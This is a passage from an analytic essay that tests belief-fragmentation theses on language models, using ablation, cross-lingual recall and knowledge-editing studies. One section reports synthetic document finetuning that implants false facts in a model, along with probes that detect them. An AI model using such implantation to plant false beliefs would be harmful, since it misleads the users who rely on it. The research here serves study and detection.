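Researchers can't inspect Ana's memory to check whether it contains one belief about the pharmacy or two, but they can come much closer to doing this with a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum make no claims about language models. The predictions below extend their theses to these models, and human beliefs could be fragmented even if all of the predictions failed. The predictions concern stored information, so they don't depend on whether a language model has beliefs.

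The pieces of text are called tokens, and most are words or parts of words. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They normally stay fixed after training, so whatever the model retains from training is in its weights. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes from the weights and the text it is processing. A fact can therefore be in the weights all the time but affect the activations only when the model is given a suitable prompt, much as Ana has standing beliefs that she rarely thinks about.

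Most language models process text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, and units called neurons, which transform the information at each point. Researchers often use probes and ablation to find out what these parts do. A probe is a small program trained to read a particular piece of information from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, though the model may not use it. Ablation means disabling part of a trained network to see which abilities it loses.

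### What fragments would mean for a model

Fragmentation constrains which facts a system can access together, regardless of where they are stored in the weights. Two facts could depend on many of the same neurons and still be in different fragments, and a cluster of neurons for geography would be a fragment only if the system could access its facts together.

For a language model, the closest thing to a place is the kind of text it learned a fact from, as defined by features such as language or format. With this substitution, Isolation implies that facts should become available in groups. Suppose a model learned a hundred unrelated facts from biographies and another hundred from quiz questions. If a change of format makes one biography fact harder to recall, it should do the same to most of the other biography facts, even if the format is unrelated to their content.

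Redundancy implies that a model trained on the same fact in both formats may store a separate copy for each. If so, researchers should be able to remove one copy and leave the other working. The Headings Principle implies that a model should retrieve a fact more easily when the prompt identifies the kind of text in which it learned that fact, even if this gives no information about the answer. That is hard to test because a model receives the context and the question in the same stream of text. The opening of a biography identifies the kind of text but may also contain part of the answer, unlike Ana's kitchen, which gives her no information about closing times.

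### One fact in two formats

Ablation is best suited to testing Redundancy. Suppose researchers invent several hundred people, among them a botanist called Ilse Marrow, and proceed as follows:

1. Make up facts about each person, such as a birthplace and an employer. Ilse was born in the town of Tarsk, and so were a few of the others.
2. Train a model on every fact in two formats, short biographies and pairs of questions and answers.
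3. Check that the model can give Ilse's birthplace in both formats.
4. Find the neurons that contribute most to its answer when it gets a question, and disable them.
5. Test it in both formats again.

If the model has a separate copy for each format, it should now fail the question but still complete the biography correctly. But it could do the same if it had a single record of Ilse's birthplace and separate routes to it from questions and biographies, because step 4 might have disabled only the route from questions. The researchers therefore need a control that distinguishes a damaged route from a damaged copy.

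The researchers could start by asking the model about the other people. If they have disabled a route that serves questions in general, the model should fail these questions too. But a route might serve only one fact, so the researchers should also look in the undamaged model for neurons that support Ilse's birthplace in both formats. Disabling these neurons should remove the fact from both formats if there is a single record, but no neurons should have this effect if there are two complete copies.

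Neurons that support both formats might only recognise the name "Ilse Marrow" or help to produce the word "Tarsk", rather than store a record linking the two. To rule this out, the model should still answer correctly, after the researchers disable these neurons, when asked where Ilse works and which other people come from Tarsk. If it has lost only the connection between Ilse and Tarsk, and has lost it in both formats, a shared record is the best explanation.

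| Test | Two copies | One record with two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Disable what supports Ilse's birthplace in questions | The question fails and the biography survives | The same, if the disabled part was a route |
| Ask questions about other people | The answers survive | The answers fail, if the route serves all questions |
| Look for neurons that support only this fact, in both formats | There are none | There are some, and disabling them removes the fact from both |

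The result could also fall in between. Suppose the ablation in step 4 lowered recall from 95 per cent to 10 per cent in questions and to 50 per cent in biographies. The two formats would then depend on partly separate parts of the model, and counting them as one copy or two would be somewhat arbitrary. The researchers could also edit the fact in one format and see whether it changed in the other.

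None of this would settle whether Isolation is true of the model. Bendaña and Mandelbaum count databases by what a mind can access together, so a model with one record of every fact could satisfy Isolation if its routes always led to the same groups of facts. The researchers would have to test whether unrelated facts from one format are retrieved together more often than facts from different formats, as in the experiment with the printer code and the dog's name.

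It is hard to tell whether a failure is in Ana's storage or her search, largely because psychologists can't disable her access to a belief and leave the belief in place. Researchers can choose all of a language model's training text, so they know how often each fact appeared and in which format. They can damage one copy of the model and compare it with an intact one on the same prompt. They can also ask thousands of questions without one affecting the next, whereas people remember their first guess when they make a second.

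Even so, ablation can mislead. *Darkness Visible* (2026) used 160 fill-in-the-blank prompts to examine one layer of a language model, and concluded that the layer's neurons mainly route information and don't retrieve facts. The neurons amplified answers that the context had already narrowed down. Researchers who disabled such neurons and saw an answer disappear could easily think they had found where the model stored it.

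### Giving one language several vocabularies

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) studies models trained on the same kind of content in forms with nothing visible in common. It uses "compartmentalization" to mean that a model treats different presentations of the same content as partly or completely distinct. In the worst case, the model learns the same thing separately for each presentation.

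A model identifies each token by a number. Howe and Wingate started with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and made c versions of it, which they called compartments. If the original vocabulary has V tokens, then token t has the number

jV + t

in compartment j, where j runs from 0 to c − 1. A word that is number 500 in the first compartment is therefore number 16,884 in the second. Each compartment received an equal share of ordinary web text. The grammar and subject matter were the same in all of them, but at the start of training the model had no information that 500 and 16,884 stood for the same word.

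The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on roughly 131 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The slowdown is the number of training steps a model with c compartments needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the same model needs with one compartment. At one level of loss, a model with 41.9 million parameters and eight compartments had a slowdown of 5.0.

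If the compartments shared nothing, we might expect about an eightfold slowdown, since each gets an eighth of the text. The actual slowdown was smaller, which could mean that they shared something, although training steps and data don't necessarily trade off in exact proportion. Both the slowdown and the final loss increased with the number of compartments. Howe and Wingate conclude that the models were using up limited capacity on several versions of the same structure.

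They checked this by varying the contents of the second of two compartments. English or Russian text there made the model worse at predicting English in the first compartment than a model with only one compartment. Random tokens, which contain nothing to learn, did not have this effect. This fits the idea that the two compartments were competing for space.

The models could nevertheless use a unified solution shared across compartments, but ordinary training didn't find it from an ordinary starting point. When training began with the same values for every version of a word, the model learned as efficiently as one with a single compartment, even though the values were free to drift apart. Howe and Wingate also trained a model with one compartment, copied what it had learned about each word into new compartments, and continued training. The model returned to its earlier course after a further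 2 per cent of the original training steps.

### Attempts to bring the compartments together

Howe and Wingate tested whether a model unifies its compartments when it sees the same text in two of them. They used paired data, in which a passage appeared first in one vocabulary and then in another. Models with 14.7 million parameters quickly learned to translate between the two almost perfectly. For most numbers of compartments, the paired data did not reduce the final loss on ordinary text, but it did once there were eight.

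The results were similar at about 1 billion parameters. With two compartments, the gap in loss between the compartmentalized model and an ordinary one grew from 0.15 to 0.24 as the share of paired data increased. With eight compartments, the gap stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 until at least a quarter of the data was paired, and was between 0.19 and 0.24 when half or more was paired. In the smaller model, a technique that discourages large weights made paired data useful with six compartments, but only when three quarters of the data was paired.

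Howe and Wingate also tried to align the representations directly. They rewarded a model with 14.7 million parameters for producing similar activations for the same passage in two vocabularies, and different activations for different passages. This closed over 80 per cent of the gap with six or eight compartments and about 26 per cent with four. With two compartments, the gap was slightly larger with alignment (0.160) than without it (0.154).

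However, each of these comparisons used only 32 passages. In an appendix, Howe and Wingate report that with 512 passages, the gap with two compartments fell to 0.088. The failure with two compartments may therefore reflect the weakness of the method more than the limits of alignment. Howe and Wingate have no definitive explanation for why both methods work better with more compartments. Perhaps sharing saves more when there are more versions to unify.

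This design forces the separation. In ordinary text, the name "Ilse Marrow" is spelled the same way in a biography and in a question, which gives a model an obvious clue for connecting them. Howe and Wingate removed every such clue. Their results show that a separation can persist through a great deal of training, but not that it would arise without their intervention. They also used models that were small by current standards and ran most conditions only once. They inferred redundancy from its drawbacks rather than using ablation to look for separate copies, and they explicitly don't claim that similar behaviour elsewhere is likely to have the same cause.

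### Two cases with natural differences

Howe and Wingate also used their method to measure how much a model shares between presentations that differ naturally. They compared a model trained on one presentation, a model trained on two with an ordinary shared vocabulary, and a model trained on two with separate vocabularies. The second model is sharing a lot if it performs like the first, and very little if it performs like the third.

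In their first case, Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. The models with a shared vocabulary predicted English only slightly better than those with separate vocabularies, and both did worse than models trained on English alone. Howe and Wingate take this as preliminary evidence of compartmentalization early in training. However, English and Chinese have few written characters in common, so the shared vocabulary differed little from separate ones. The larger models were also trained too little to support conclusions about scale.

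The second case is close to the experiment with Ilse Marrow. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them as biographies and as questions with answers. Models with 35 million parameters then had to complete biographies:

| Training | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

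The models that had seen questions in training answered nearly all of them correctly. So the model with a shared vocabulary could give almost every fact when answering questions but fewer than a fifth of them in a biography, even though it was trained on both. These figures are averages over three runs.

Howe and Wingate think the formats competed for capacity and the less ambiguous one won. The model with separate vocabularies also had a second set of parameters for its tokens, which may account for some of its advantage. Whatever its cause, the difference isn't what we would expect if a model automatically stored each fact once and could retrieve it in any format. But the facts missing from biographies might all have been in a single store that was hard to access from the biography format. Howe and Wingate could have tested this by disabling whatever supported the model's answers to questions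 and checking whether it still gave the biography answers it had previously got right.

### Facts a model can give in one setting but not another

Larger models also fail to recall facts that they can give in answer to other questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a wrong answer means that a model lacks the fact or can't find it. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

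The study counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given something like its original context, usually about a hundred words of the article leading up to the missing name or date. It counts the fact as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they did not know between a quarter and a third of them.

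Part of this gap comes from the definitions. There are two tests of encoding and a model has to pass only one, whereas it has to pass all four tests of knowledge. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing any test, whatever the context, and that the results were independent. It would encode

1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent

of the facts and know

0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent.

Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the actual contribution of the definitions is smaller. We can't determine from the gap alone how much recall depends on context.

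Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most popular articles and 94.5 per cent of those from the least popular. Among the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 84.6 per cent of those from the most popular articles and 63.3 per cent of those from the least popular. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Reversing the order did not make multiple-choice questions harder for any of the 13 models. Similarly, moving between the beach and the water affected the divers' recall but not their recognition. A single store with better and worse cues can explain both results.

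Rewording a question had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. This is some evidence against the idea that irrelevant changes of context open different fragments. But Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance under each wording, which could stay the same if rewording made some facts harder to recall and others easier.

When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored, since the facts don't require long inferences. This explanation resembles the repeated search that Morton and colleagues proposed for people, and fits less well with the sleeping-dogs rule.

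### Facts tied to a language

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models had probably learned in only one language. They wrote 384 questions about articles that existed in just one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, and had the questions translated into the other 11 languages. One example is Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

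Researchers took the facts a model could give in the original language and counted how many it could also give in each of the other languages. GPT-4o managed 67 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65 per cent, though newer models have since replaced both. Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Gemini's highest rate was 100 per cent, from German to Indonesian, and its lowest was 23.5 per cent, from Portuguese to Japanese.

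Goldman and colleagues then gave a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, various hints:

| Prompt | Facts that transferred |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 62.3% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| The name of the original language | 70.0% |
| The original language and the title of the article | 75.8% |
| The relevant passage in the original language | 96.0% |

The third row is the closest result to what the Headings Principle predicts. The name of a language rarely reveals the answer, but it identifies the texts from which the model learned the fact. The title is weaker evidence because it can contain the answer, as "Tobias Meister" would. Even the language name could work as an ordinary cue in a single store, by suggesting that the question is about German dubbing rather than, for instance, Indonesian. A better test would use facts unrelated to the country where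 people speak the language.

Goldman and colleagues also had to assume that a fact without an article in some language was rare in that language's training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) takes a more direct approach by removing facts from the target language's training data. Removing sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact was not enough, perhaps because the model could put the fact together from the rest of the document.

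The same study proposes two explanations for a drop in accuracy, one of which sounds a lot like belief fragments. If someone's name appears repeatedly in neutral Persian sentences, the model may build a shallow, Persian-only representation of that person, which weakens what it had learned from English. To confirm this explanation, researchers would have to find the Persian representation and show that disabling it made the English fact available again.

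### Does one fact have several supports?

If models sometimes have several copies of a fact, ablation should be able to find them. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reported pairs of "degenerate knowledge neurons". Disabling either neuron in a pair made little difference to the probability of the right answer, but disabling both lowered it a lot. Monolingual models had such pairs as well as multilingual ones, so the pairs aren't just versions of a fact in different languages.

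A single copy of a fact can also produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever the total signal for that answer is at least 1, and two neurons contribute 1 each. The model still answers correctly if it loses either neuron, but not if it loses both. The neurons could be two copies of the fact, or two parts of a single record that is stronger than it needs to be. In either case, they support the answer to the same prompt, whereas Redundancy concerns copies that operate in different contexts.

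*Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts that expressed the same fact in different words. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 77 per cent of the facts had largely different neurons for different wordings, according to all three methods used to find the relevant neurons. Erasing the neurons for one wording of such a fact rarely affected the other wordings. On a scale where higher scores mean more successful erasure, the average score was 0.34 for the original wording and 0.04 for the others. For the remaining facts, the score for the other wordings was 0.30.

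They could erase a fact more generally by removing the neurons for all its wordings, but this badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Suppressing certain attention scores made the neurons for the current wording less active but hardly affected those for other wordings. They conclude that attention selects which neurons a model uses to express a fact.

This could mean that a model has many copies of a fact and attention selects among them, or that the neurons are parts of different routes. The methods for finding the neurons may also be unreliable, since even facts that counted as consistent had few neurons in common across wordings. By one method, the proportion of neurons that appeared for more than one wording averaged 0.16 for these facts and 0.03 for the others.

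*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) comes closest to the two-format experiment. It disables the parameters that support a fact in one task, tests the fact in another, and concludes that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. Redundancy predicts this result, but so does a single record with several routes, unless the experiment controls for damaged routes. According to the paper, whether models use shared parameters for facts in different languages is largely unanswered.

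Another result from the same month suggests caution about the word "copy". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that a model can compute one fact along several equivalent paths, each with steps in multiple layers. The researchers could make a model use these paths by intervening, but they don't know whether it uses them all in normal operation. Some may be remnants of training. If so, a model could have spare paths to a fact that never affect its answers, and these wouldn't explain why it answers differently in different contexts.

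Other findings point to shared access. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a particular person or thing, and found candidates in the early layers of seven models. These neurons responded consistently across nicknames, acronyms, misspellings and different languages. They might be a common entry point for everything the model has stored about someone, like the heading of a mental file. But the model could still store separate records beyond that entry point, just as Ana could recognise the pharmacy's name in the kitchen and at the office and recall a different closing time in each.

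*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tested whether one ablation could remove a fact from every language. In the models it used, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process a given token. The researchers compared languages in which a model answered a question correctly with languages in which it didn't, and used the comparison to choose which experts to disable.

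After the ablation, the model GLM-4.5-Air could not answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. For those facts, all the languages seem to have depended on a shared part of the network, which could be either a stored record or a route to it. The model could still answer the other 82 per cent in at least one language. Some languages may have had support of their own, or the ablation may have missed part of a shared record. The ablation was much less effective when the model had originally answered correctly in more than 80 per cent of languages. Perhaps facts that a model expresses consistently have more robust support, though the study describes this as speculative.

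### Different authors instead of different fragments

A language model may give inconsistent answers because it is predicting different writers, rather than because of how it stores or finds facts. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models learn to represent the beliefs and goals of the people whose text they predict. Because those people disagree, a model that predicts them well should say different things depending on who seems to be writing.

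If a model is trained on a pharmacy's website that lists its closing time as eight and a forum where residents repeatedly say it closes at six, it may answer "eight" in text that resembles a website and "six" in text that resembles a forum. Both answers could still come from a single, consistent store that contains the right time and the residents' mistake. A defender of the Web can use the same explanation for why the dog salivates again in room A.

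Some recent evidence suggests that models process their own answer and somebody else's belief differently. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes an AI system that proposes and runs experiments on other models. In one of its studies, a prompt said that someone held a false belief, for instance that James thought the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles. The model then had to say either where the final really was or where James thought it was.

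In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, disabling one attention head lowered accuracy about the other person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy about the facts remained at 0.71. Disabling three other heads lowered accuracy about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy about the other person's belief to 1.00. The study calls both kinds "belief heads". It also found them in a larger Pythia model and reproduced the result in the OLMo family of models.

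This makes the author explanation more plausible, but the evidence is only indirect. The prompts stated what James believed, so the model didn't have to work out an author's beliefs from the style of a text or recall them from training. The heads may also route information rather than store it. If the second group normally prevents the model from repeating what the prompt says about James, disabling it would produce these results and leave the stored fact about the World Cup intact. We therefore can't infer from two separable sets of heads that the model has two stores of beliefs.

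The author explanation also works better for contradictions than for gaps. Calderon and colleagues and Goldman and colleagues mostly describe gaps, where a model fails to produce a fact rather than confidently asserting its negation. A model might fail to say in Japanese who dubs Brad Pitt in German because few people writing in Japanese would know. But if the model knew the answer and was only imitating their ignorance, we might expect a suggestion to use its knowledge from other languages to help considerably. Such a suggestion increased transfer by only about two percentage points.

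Differences between authors can't explain Howe and Wingate's main results, because the text in every compartment came from the same source. That text gave the models no basis for associating different vocabularies with writers who held different beliefs. Howe and Wingate's biographies and questions also contained the same facts about the same people.

The experiment with Ilse Marrow could separate the two explanations in a similar way. The researchers would attribute every biography and question in the training data to the same named author, and make sure the two formats never contradicted each other. If recall still depended on the format, it wouldn't be because the model expected different authors to believe different things. In a second version, two named authors would disagree about Ilse's birthplace, each writing in both formats. If the model's answers followed the author's name regardless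 of format, it would be modelling what each author believes.

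## Revision inside a trained language model

When Ana hears at the office that the pharmacy closes at eight, her stored information changes. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a user's correction doesn't affect the next conversation. We therefore have to decide what revising a model means before we can derive predictions about revision from Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theses.

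Developers can train a model further on new text, which changes its weights gradually. Researchers can also make a targeted edit, a small change to the weights calculated to replace one fact with another. A model can also reconcile conflicting claims within one prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged.

| Kind of revision | What changes | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights, wherever training changes them | Locality, Multiple Resistance, and whether contradictions persist between contexts |
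| Targeted edit | The weights of a few layers that researchers choose | Locality, and whether contradictions persist between contexts |
| Reconciliation in a prompt | Only the activations | Whether a model repairs contradictions within one context, and the first step of Merge |

Locality is about where a mind makes its own changes. If a targeted edit doesn't spread, the researchers may have put it in the wrong place. Further training is a fairer test of locality because the researchers don't choose which weights store the new fact.

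### Edits and their consequences

Suppose a model learned from both biographies and questions that Ilse Marrow was born in Tarsk, and researchers then use only questions to teach it a different town. Locality predicts that the model will still complete her biography with "Tarsk". It should also keep its old answers about facts that follow from her birthplace, such as her country of birth, if it stored those answers elsewhere.

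Outdated consequences are weaker evidence for fragments than outdated biographies are. Outdated consequences do count against the Web, which holds that when one belief changes, all the others adjust. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect automatic repair within a fragment only for explicit contradictions, so an implied fact could stay out of date even within a single fragment. A single store containing both premises and conclusions would have the same problem if nothing recalculated the conclusions.

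Hase and colleagues helped to start this kind of testing in 2021, when they asked whether updating a fact in a language model also changed what followed from it. A later set of tests, RippleEdits, divides the consequences into types. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports these results for 100 edits with AlphaEdit, a method for targeted editing:

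| Type of question, with an example | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The subject under another name: who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | 100% |
| A fact about the new answer: what is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48% |
| A fact that follows from the relation: who is the new sibling's sibling? | 21% |
| The subject under a description: who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% |

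The zero may result from the editing method. Methods like AlphaEdit attach the new fact to the activations that a model produces when it processes the subject's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain Prince's name, so those activations may not occur in the edited layers. The edit would then have no effect on the answer, regardless of how the model stores facts.

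Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, separated questions whose answers appear in the new fact from questions whose answers don't. If the new fact is that Keir Starmer is prime minister of the United Kingdom, the year of the prime minister's birth is an answer the model has to supply from what it already knows. They tested a version of Llama with about 1 billion parameters:

| How the model received the new fact | Answer in the new fact | Answer not in the new fact |
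|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Further training on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT, a targeted edit (better of two versions) | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND, an editor trained to spread facts | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| In the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Even with the new fact in the prompt, the model correctly answered only 22.4 per cent of the harder questions. Many of these questions concern obscure people and things, and the model often lacks the other information it needs. Most of the failures are therefore not evidence about how edits spread. The smaller gap between 22.4 per cent and the 7.8 to 12.7 per cent that the standard methods achieved still needs explaining.

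PropMEND closed this gap with a second network, which adjusts each change to the weights so that the model can answer questions that depend on the new fact. In another test with better-known people and things, it scored 64.0 per cent when the second network had seen them and the relations in training, but 17.7 per cent in the hardest unfamiliar cases. So how far a change spreads depends heavily on how researchers make it. A single store with imperfect generalisation explains this as well as fragments do, since the test didn't vary the context in which the model had learned each fact.

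*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that edits a fact together with others linked to it. In 200 cases requiring two to four steps of reasoning, the method scored 9.4 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier method. Its lead grew from 6.3 per cent with two steps to 15.8 per cent with four. The result fits the idea that a model stores linked facts separately, but those facts could still be separate entries in one store.

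### Editing a fact in one language

Edits across languages are a more direct test of Locality, because the fact stays the same and only the presentation changes. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English and tested them in four other languages. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. These are the success rates for one set of facts in Llama-3.1-8B:

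| Editing method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| ROME | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| MEMIT | 5.2% | 13.0% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |

With AlphaEdit, over 40 per cent of the edits failed in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, as we would expect from Locality, but more than half succeeded. The edits probably caused these successes. MEMIT's edits mostly failed even in English, and the new answer was then rarely more probable in any language, so it is unlikely that the new answer was already more probable wherever the model had never learned the old one. Edits made in English with ROME succeeded more often in German than in English, which we wouldn't expect if the model stored facts separately for each language.

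Verma and colleagues also worked out why an edit weakens between languages. These editing methods treat part of a layer as a table that turns one list of numbers, the key, into another, the value. Let r₁ be the change that an edit makes to the value for the English key. When the model gets the question in another language, it computes a different key. With ROME, the edit then changes the value by only

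α × r₁,

where α measures how well the new key matches the English one. For German, α reached about 0.4 near the twelfth layer, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

The other language may also need a different change, r₂. We can divide r₂ into a part in the same direction as r₁, which equals γ × r₁, and a part at right angles to it, r⊥. The squared gap between the change the language needs and the change it gets, relative to the size of the original edit, is

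|r₂ − αr₁|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|².

Suppose α is 0.4, γ is 0.5, and r⊥ is 0.9 times as long as r₁. The gap is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and raising α to 0.5 would remove only 0.01 of it. Verma and colleagues found that the part at right angles, r⊥, was the main obstacle. When they trained a model to align its languages more closely, α increased substantially, but the edits transferred only somewhat better.

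These results could equally mean that each language has its own copy of a fact or that the languages share one record and reach it by different routes. The change r₂, which an editing method would make in the other language, could produce the new answer by altering a route to the fact instead of the fact. Verma and colleagues caution that the layer where these methods write isn't necessarily where the model stores the fact.

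Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, used 1,010 facts rooted in Chinese culture and paired each with an English version. They made 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B with MEMIT, which worked much better here than it did for Verma and colleagues:

| Language of the edits | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

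After MEMIT's English edits, the model scored 44 per cent in Chinese, but much of that may be partial credit for wrong answers, because Hu and colleagues scored individual tokens. We can estimate how much from another method, PMET. PMET's English edits probably had little or no effect, since the model then scored 19.6 per cent in English, the same as after MEMIT's Chinese edits. Yet it still scored 43.2 per cent in Chinese. If these figures are close to what an unedited model would score, MEMIT's edits hardly carried over in either direction.

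This is the strongest result for Locality among the targeted edits. But like the method in Verma and colleagues' study, MEMIT writes to layers that researchers choose, so it may have changed only the route from one language. Further training in one language would be a better test.

### Implanted facts that spread

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model further on thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that another language model has written to treat a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 documents for each. They compared the results with those from AlphaEdit and from system prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible.

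One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. After training on the documents, the model mostly answered such questions as if the implanted facts were true, though less reliably for those that most blatantly contradicted basic knowledge. A false law of gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find exoplanets. Edits made with AlphaEdit, by contrast, rarely had effects beyond the edited fact.

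This is evidence against a strict version of Locality, on which a fact learned from documents should be available mainly in documents. The coding tasks looked very different from the training text. By contrast, Howe and Wingate's much smaller models, when writing a biography, often couldn't recall facts they could give in answer to a question. A single store that generalises well, but not perfectly, is a simpler explanation than many fragments. Someone who thinks models have fragments could say that 40,000 documents of many kinds put copies of the fact into many of them, but it isn't clear why one of these would be the fragment for programming an oven.

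Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. For most kinds of fact, it classified the implanted claim as true and the original as false. This result gives no sign that the model kept an unchanged copy of the original fact for other contexts, though the probe might have missed one because the test used only statements based on multiple-choice questions.

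In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to find any consistent difference between the false facts and genuine knowledge. The probes detected most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. The probes may have detected a trace left by the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so their success doesn't show that the model had stored the false facts separately.

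### Varied contexts or more repetition

If Multiple Resistance holds for language models, a fact learned in many contexts should be harder to change than one learned in a single context. Facts that appear in many contexts usually also appear more often, so an experimenter would have to keep the number of repetitions equal. For example, the experimenter could show a model Ilse's birthplace 1,000 times in questions, and another botanist's birthplace 100 times in questions and 100 times in each of nine other formats. The experimenter would then train the model on a new birthplace for each person, using only questions.

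If the model stores a separate copy for each format, the other botanist's old birthplace should remain in the nine formats without corrections. In questions, it should be easier to change than Ilse's, because it appeared there only a tenth as often during training. If the model instead has a single store, and varied training strengthens the one record, the other botanist's birthplace should be at least as hard to change as Ilse's, even in questions.

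The closest existing results measure how well a model learns a fact or keeps to it under pressure, not how easily later training replaces it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but greatly improved its performance on tasks that depended on the fact indirectly.

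They also kept the amount of training the same but replaced most of the documents with repetitions of a smaller set. The model adopted the more plausible claims about as well as before. But for one blatantly false claim, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80 per cent with 40,000 documents to 50 per cent with 2,000. Frequency can't explain this drop, because the model saw the same amount of text about the claim in both cases. However, more varied documents probably also mention more of the claim's consequences, which would help a model with a single store too.

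Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model keeps to an answer more firmly if it can also answer related questions. They collected 2,000 facts and an average of about eight related questions for each. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model gets the fact right, and p₁ to pₘ its shares for the m related questions. The consistency score is

p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

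Suppose a model always states the fact correctly, always answers four of eight related questions correctly, and gets each of the other four right half the time. Its score is (0.5⁴)^(1/8), or about 0.71.

Xu and colleagues selected facts that a model gave correctly every time when nothing in the prompt interfered. They then added misleading material to the prompt, such as a conversation in which other AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The table compares the 35 per cent of facts with the lowest consistency scores with the 35 per cent with the highest.

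| Model | Loss of accuracy, low consistency | Loss of accuracy, high consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

These results fit Conservatism, one of the Web's theses, better than they fit Multiple Resistance. The score measures how well a model answers questions about related facts, not how many copies of one fact it has, so a high-scoring fact may be harder to dislodge because of its connections. Frequency is another possible explanation, since the model under test had probably seen popular facts more often. Xu and colleagues had another model rate each fact's popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for the high-consistency facts and 4 for the low-consistency ones.

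In a further experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had got wrong. One version trained on many rewordings of each question. Another also learned to give the same answer when related or irrelevant text came before the question. Both answered over 92 per cent of the questions correctly without interference. With misleading prompts, accuracy fell to 30.9 per cent for the first version and 60.6 per cent for the second. Two differences that don't involve copies could explain the second version's higher accuracy. It began from a model that had already finished the first kind of training, so it had more training overall, and it had practised ignoring the surrounding text, which is much of what the test required.

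### Contradictory answers in different contexts

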